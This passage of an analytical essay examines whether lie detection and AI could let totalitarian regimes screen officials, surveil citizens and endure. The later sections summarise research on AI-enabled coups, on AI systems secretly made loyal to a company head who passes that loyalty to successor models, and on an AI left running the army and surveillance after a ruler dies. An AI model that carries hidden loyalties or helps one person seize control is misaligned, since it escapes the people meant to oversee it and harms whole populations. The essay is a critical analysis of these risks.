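Scanning Gorbachev in 1985 might have revealed little. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan describes him as more or less a "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunist". He thinks Gorbachev did not see the danger of his reforms until only a swift return to mass murder could have kept him in power. Such a man could have truthfully told an examiner that he wanted to preserve Soviet rule. The regime would have needed to know whether he would kill to preserve it, and he may never have asked himself that.

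Mao already suspected Deng of capitalist leanings, so he did not need a machine to identify Deng as a risk. A much earlier scan might have found that Deng still believed in the revolution. Caplan suggests that Deng may have lost that faith because the Red Guards, the young militants of Mao's Cultural Revolution, crippled his son.

Deng's later career suggests that screening out doubters could remove a leader the party would later need. The New York Review of Books (1991) compares the 1989 crackdown in Beijing with the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. In Beijing, Deng sided with the hard-liners, and his authority was just enough to overcome divisions in the army and crush the protests in Tiananmen Square. In Moscow, Gorbachev did not join the plotters, and the article suggests that the Communist system might conceivably have survived if he had. Deng had abandoned much of Mao's programme,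 but he was willing to use force to keep the party in power. Excluding him might have prolonged totalitarianism in China, but it would also have deprived the party of the man who held it together in 1989.

Except for Khrushchev's, these cases suggest that the regimes lacked the will to exclude reformers more than the means to identify them. Caplan largely agrees. In a 2010 Econlib post, he blamed the Soviet collapse on "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev" and wrote that Stalin, in the same position, would have murdered a few million people and kept power.

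Later rulers may be more determined to stay in power, though. Caplan suggests in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that future totalitarians could learn from history how to prolong their rule. The historian Stephen Kotkin says in ChinaTalk's *Kotkin on China* that avoiding a Soviet-style collapse is Xi Jinping's "life project" and the big subject at the Communist Party's school for officials. China is authoritarian in Caplan's terms, but a totalitarian government could study the same events. If it concluded that it must never promote another Gorbachev, it would have far more use for a scanner than the Politburo did in 1985.

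### North Korea

The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations without brain scans. Isolation, nuclear weapons and a ruling family have so far been enough to keep the regime in power. On the Utilitarian Podcast, Caplan said that the regime had eliminated almost all external pressure and had at least come close to perfecting "the engineering design of tyranny". He gave Kim Jong Un an 80% chance of ruling until he dies.

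Readers of Caplan's blog debated how much hereditary succession matters. One suggested that dictators get rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as themselves, so their successors tend to be milder, whereas a dynasty can select an heir who is just as brutal. Another replied that brutality may skip a generation and that a family offers few candidates. Caplan answered that hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence in the North Korean design. In Syria, the Assad dynasty lasted through only one succession. Svolik recounts that Hafez al-Assad spent his last years eliminating potential challengers to his son Bashar, who became president in 2000. Rebels overthrew Bashar in December 2024.

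North Korea is good evidence that a totalitarian regime can last for decades without a reliable detector, but poor evidence about whether one can last for centuries, because it has been through only two successions. A regime with an even chance of collapsing at each succession would survive two of them a quarter of the time.

### The ruler and the operators

If dictators do eliminate people as ruthless as themselves, a detector could make the succession problem worse. The regime would benefit from a ruthless believer as its next leader, but the current leader would see such a person as a rival. A leader who controlled the detector would probably use it to test loyalty to himself. This could still help with succession, because he could name an heir and keep checking that the heir was not plotting. Most autocrats avoid naming a successor, according to Good Authority, because an heir could build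 up support and remove them early. But an heir who passed every test of loyalty to the ruler could still change course after the ruler died.

Loyalty to a leader can also be hard to define. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Torigian describes Chinese elite politics under Mao and in the 1980s as depending on getting along with a suspicious leader who kept changing his mind and whose thoughts were hard to guess. An official who sincerely supports a policy might be considered disloyal a year later because the leader has changed his mind.

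A regime could test its officials every year in case their beliefs changed, but it would have trouble testing the leader. A leader who had begun to doubt could abolish the test or tell the examiners to pass him. A ruling committee might require the leader to pass an annual scan to stay in office. Svolik points out, however, that dictatorships have no independent authority to enforce agreements between a ruler and his allies, and that an established autocrat no longer has to fear those allies.

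A strong party would have the best chance of enforcing such a rule. Egorov and Sonin think institutionalised ruling parties can solve the succession problem, citing Mexico's PRI until 1994 and the Chinese Communist Party from 1976 to 2019. Regular rotation at the top of the Chinese party has since ended under Xi, so even a strong party may be unable to hold its leader to the rules.

The people who ran the machine would gain power too. They could pass their friends and flag their rivals, and they would collect secrets about every senior official. Khrushchev's victory in 1957 shows how valuable such secrets can be. A ruler could protect himself by having two agencies test the same officials and each other. But he might not want accurate results. Caplan notes that real totalitarian regimes heavily persecute even their loyal followers, whom an accurate test would clear.

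Even an honestly run test might promote leaders who endanger the regime. Caplan thinks that revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", and that cautious opportunists vastly outnumber them after two generations. A scan for sincere belief would reverse that change. It would exclude people like Gorbachev, but it might bring back leaders who, like Hitler, start wars they cannot win.

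### Sending officials abroad

Testing officials when they return from abroad could ease the totalitarian dilemma. Suppose that travel raises the share of sceptics among officials from 20% to 50%. If 100 travellers take the test from the earlier example, 10 sceptics and 42 loyal officials pass. About 19% of those who pass are sceptics, close to the 20% before travel. One test would roughly cancel the effect of travel, but the regime would have to bar nearly half the travellers from high office. A second test with independent errors would reduce the share of sceptics to about 5%.

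Officials who expected to fail the scan might not come home, unless the regime kept their families as hostages. Those who did return could tell colleagues what they had seen. The regime could still use those who failed as advisers, but its leaders would then depend on people they did not trust. The regime would also remain poor at producing new ideas of its own. Scanning would ease the dilemma but not remove it.

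### Detectors in other hands

The regime's opponents could use detectors too. If Hanson is right about rebellions, would-be plotters need to find out who would join them without revealing themselves to an informer. A cheap portable detector would let them test each recruit. The regime would try to keep such devices to itself, which would be easier with a room-sized scanner than with software on a phone.

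In free countries, reliable lie detection might help to prevent tyranny. In an essay for Edge, the writer Sam Harris calls deception perhaps the principal enemy of human cooperation, and says that lies sustain genocides and other misdeeds. He imagines a society with detectors behind the panelling of courtrooms and boardrooms, where people are generally expected to tell the truth at press conferences and job interviews. He accepts that the machines would make mistakes, but points out that courts already imprison innocent people. With such machines, voters could ask a presidential candidate whether he would leave office after losing an election.

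David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who have written about the danger of malevolent leaders, favour research into tests of malevolence that people cannot fake. Such tests might help keep malevolent people out of power. Althaus has acknowledged that some of this research could also help a totalitarian state, and that better tests would have made a difference in the past only if there had also been norms for acting on the results. Voters can act on a failed test only while they are free to reject the candidate. Once a totalitarian party controls both the elections and the testing machines, it can decide who takes the test and what counts as failing.

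## How has the argument been extended to AI?

A party that controls the testing machines still needs people to run them, and it needs officials and soldiers to act on the results. Later writers think AI could take over much of this work. They describe AI systems that judge who is loyal, read everyone's communications, or replace officials and soldiers altogether.

### Judging who is loyal

In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe lists four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, one of which is "robust totalitarianism". He thinks advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and ubiquitous sensors and digital footprints could help to bring it about. While Caplan worried about how a regime might control its own officials, Dafoe worries that power would move from the public to leaders, so that even democracies could become totalitarian.

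In a more extreme version of the idea, a dictator's AI systems would assess every citizen individually, using lie detection that hardly ever failed. AI makes the scale plausible, because copies of a system could interview a whole country at once, while a human examiner can question only a few people a day. Accuracy is a harder problem, because a regime has few reliable examples of hidden disloyalty to train a model on.

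Rafferty (2021) argued in the *Journal of Futures Studies* that Caplan had missed most of the danger from brain technology. Several companies want to sell the general public brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. Rafferty thinks that within a century a state could use them to monitor the minds of all its citizens. Some of these devices can also stimulate the brain. A state could cause pain whenever its software detected a hostile thought, or make people feel affection for the leader and leave them unable to feel anger.

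A regime that could make its officials loyal in this way would not need to find the disloyal ones. Caplan's list included a milder version, drugs that make people docile. But Rafferty expects the devices to detect dissent "without fail", and current decoders are far less reliable than that. A ruler would also have to persuade his generals to accept the implants, which would give them a strong reason to stage a coup.

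In the summer of 2022, China's Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center announced a device that sounded much like Caplan's scanner. It combined readings of facial expressions, electrical signals from the brain and skin conductivity. Sankaran (2022), in *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people's loyalty*, reported for the Independent that party members read articles about the party and received a score. Asia Financial, summarising The Times, reported that 43 people were monitored, all party members on the institute's own research team. The institute deleted its post after a public outcry.

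It is unclear whether the device measured loyalty. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* quotes the institute's text, which describes measuring "concentration, recognition and mastery" of political education so that organisers could improve their teaching. A sceptic who studied hard might do well on a test of attention. But Radio Free Asia also reported that the device measured how far people "feel grateful to the CCP", and Sankaran reported that the institute wanted to strengthen party members' determination to be grateful. Sankaran noted that no peer-reviewed study supported the institute's claims, and neither outlet reported a test on people already known to be disloyal.

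Companies are selling related equipment to the police. At an exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, the Chinese firm Tiandy showed a camera that it said could measure the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of six people at once in about ten seconds. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Tiandy claimed over 90% accuracy for measuring vital signs, not for detecting lies. The police would still have to guess why a suspect's heart was racing. The system can also flag officers who break the rules, for example by questioning a suspect alone. That could interest a ruler who does not trust his own examiners.

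### Reading everyone's messages

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a kind of surveillance that, unlike a lie detector, does not require people to sit a test. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that powerful AI could break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It could list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who never say so, and find "pockets of disloyalty" early enough for the government to crush them.

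Caplan thought that surveillance mattered little, because closet sceptics behave as the party expects. If Amodei is right, their behaviour still reveals their scepticism. Reading officials' messages would then be a way to screen the elite, with some advantages over a scanner. An official can prepare for an annual test, but he has to write messages every day for decades. The regime could also search old records. If Gorbachev were a student today, much of what he said about Stalinism would probably be stored on somebody's phone.

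An ambitious official who doubted the regime would learn to write nothing revealing. Amodei suggests that recording devices might also capture in-person conversations, but a careful official could keep his doubts out of those too. The system would then have to infer a belief he never expressed. Amodei says such lists of dissenters may be "frighteningly plausible", but he offers no evidence that AI can identify people who are trying hard to hide what they think.

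The Chinese Communist Party already judges its officials by their everyday behaviour. *China Communist Party tightens discipline and loyalty* (2026) reports that a party resolution in autumn 2026 calls for vetting and promoting officials according to their "party spirit", as shown in their work, conduct, remarks, social contacts and family values. The party's anti-corruption bodies have also begun to use AI, partly to automate auditing. Cowhig (2026), in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, points out that the results depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. A party that had gathered all its officials' records to look for embezzlement could try to use them to look for doubt as well, though that is much harder.

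### Does AI surveillance work?

There is some evidence that AI helps autocracies prevent protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. The places that buy the most AI are therefore also the most restless, which makes its effect hard to measure, so the study used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. When the weather favoured protest, there was less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together halved it. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference.

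The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability. Preventing protests would also do little about the danger that most concerned Caplan, since Gorbachev came to power through promotion.

An AI system that judges opinions has to learn from what people write, and frightened people do not write what they think. Facial recognition does not depend on honesty in this way, because the police only need to match a face to a name. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". He used ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's censorship model, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's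 cracked up to be* (2023). Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially in political crises, and that more data did not easily solve the problem.

Data from free countries did help, however. Yang and Margaret Roberts discuss this flow of information in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). By eliminating the free countries that tempt its officials to doubt, Caplan's world government would therefore also lose the writing that best teaches a machine to recognize doubt. It could use old archives until people changed how they expressed themselves.

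*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) goes further and calls the perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". One reason it gives is that real threats are rare. If one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat, an AI system that classifies 99% of people correctly will raise about 100 false alarms for every threat it finds, and acting on them all would anger innocent people.

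This arithmetic is less of a problem for screening an elite. If a fifth of officials were sceptics, about 96% of those flagged by the same system would be sceptics. A better system could also work on the whole population. With 99.999% accuracy, about nine in ten alarms would be genuine, even if only one citizen in 10,000 was a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian's better argument is that accuracy may never get that high, because people change their behaviour once they know what the system detects, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

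They also describe how Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. The cameras did not stop women from defying the code or millions of people from joining the protests of January 2026. The regime survived through extreme violence, which still required men willing to shoot and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

### Replacing officials and soldiers

Amodei thinks today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to be as cruel as their rulers want. Even China's high-tech surveillance relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out. There are small signs that this reliance on people is changing. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments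 hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a leader might come to rule without relying on other people. A government starts to replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems and robots, perhaps because it fears falling behind a rival. The head of state, who is often the formal head of the armed forces, insists that the systems obey him. In a crisis, there is little time to add safeguards. Eventually the systems do enough of the work that strikes and refusals to cooperate no longer matter, and the leader can replace even the allies who helped him take power.

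If AI systems held all the important offices, a person's secret doubts about the regime would hardly matter. This would help a regime far more than a brain scanner could, but it would require AI and robots far more capable than those of 2025.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, suggested in a 2024 article on stable totalitarianism that a ruler could direct an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death and give it control of the army, the surveillance network and cyber defences. Digital error correction, which repairs damaged data, could keep the system's goals from changing over the centuries. If this worked, the regime would not need a successor to the ruler, which would solve Caplan's succession problem.

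But preserving instructions exactly may not be enough, because the AI system would have to decide what a long-dead ruler would have wanted in situations he never imagined. Gorbachev thought his reforms would save Soviet rule, though they helped end it. An AI system could make a similar mistake while trying to achieve the ruler's goals.

### The loyalty of the machines

A ruler who relied on AI would also have to find out whether it was really loyal to him. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself. He could order them to build this loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on in turn. If an army later bought robots that ran on those systems, he could use them to seize power.

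In some ways an AI system is easier to test than a minister. Examiners can copy it, put the copies through thousands of invented situations and study its training data. According to Forethought, attempts to train AI to deceive its users had produced only basic deception that was easy to discover. But more advanced systems may hide their loyalties better, and an outside inspector may have weaker AI than the company being inspected.

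A mistake would also be more dangerous than with human officials. A disloyal minister needs accomplices, who might betray him, but thousands of AI systems from the same compromised source can all turn on the ruler at once. He could buy from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for democracies, but then he would have to trust several groups of engineers. Lie detection might therefore remain useful for testing the few people who built and maintained the systems. It could also help the ruler during the transition to AI, when the officials he planned to replace could still stop him.

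China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, reportedly warned in September 2026 that AI could pose an immediate risk to Communist rule (The News International, *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact*, 2026).

### Could one country dominate the world?

In his correspondence with Bostrom, Caplan doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to subjugate the world. Amodei is less sure that rivals would catch up in time, because each generation of AI can help design the next, which could make a small lead insurmountable. But he also considers China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, which gives Caplan's doubt some support for now.

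Amodei fears that even if no country wins, several powers could each use AI to repress their own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Caplan had already accepted that a world of a few totalitarian states would be nearly as stable as a single one. His objection to an AI monopoly therefore does not rule out this outcome, though any free country would still tempt officials elsewhere.

AI might also weaken the other side of Caplan's totalitarian dilemma, in which isolated regimes fall behind because they innovate poorly. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms produced about 49% more software products within two years of winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest. But China was an authoritarian country that traded with the rest of the world, so an isolated totalitarian regime may not see the same gains. If AI systems eventually do most research, a regime could develop new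 technology without giving its scientists any freedom.

To counter these dangers, Amodei wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and, ideally, to become dominant in AI together, with firm limits on how they use it at home. Caplan, by contrast, preferred to keep power spread among competing governments. A dominant alliance of democracies would still consist of separate countries, but he would presumably worry about what it might become.

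### The 80,000 Hours estimate

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at about 0.3% over roughly the next century. It multiplies three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone tries to use it that way, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The second guess looks low, because the same article describes how Kim Il-sung took blood transfusions from young people to prolong his life, and how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension. If someone were certain to try, the overall risk would be about 1.3%. The last guess is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist.

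The estimate also appears to have changed a great deal. Althaus quoted the article as giving odds of about 1 in 30,000, and thought the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling a significant part of humanity's future was considerably higher. 80,000 Hours says it has updated the article in response to feedback. At a constant 0.3% per century, the risk over 1,000 years would be about 3%, not far from Caplan's 5%. But the two figures are based on different definitions of the outcome, and neither isolates the effect of lie detection.

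### Legal limits

Free countries have begun to restrict some of these technologies. The European Union's AI Act forbids employers and schools to use AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It classifies AI lie detectors for the police as high-risk but does not ban them, and it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. In the United States, a 1988 law stops most private employers from using lie detectors but exempts the government, so it did not protect the employees whom Patel's FBI tested. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado and California have added neural data to their privacy laws.

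European and American rules on emotion recognition and lie detection nearly reverse Caplan's rule for technology, since they restrict private employers but leave security agencies much freer. Amodei points out that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and could then use AI to work out most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He favours new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to close this gap.

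None of these laws binds China or North Korea, and international courts have little power over a government that can leave them. Nikolay Glukhin staged a solo protest in 2019, and after Moscow's metro cameras identified him, he took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. He won in 2023, and Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the decision as a landmark ruling against mass facial recognition without strict safeguards. Russia had left the court's jurisdiction by then, and the judges could hear the case only because Glukhin had filed it earlier.
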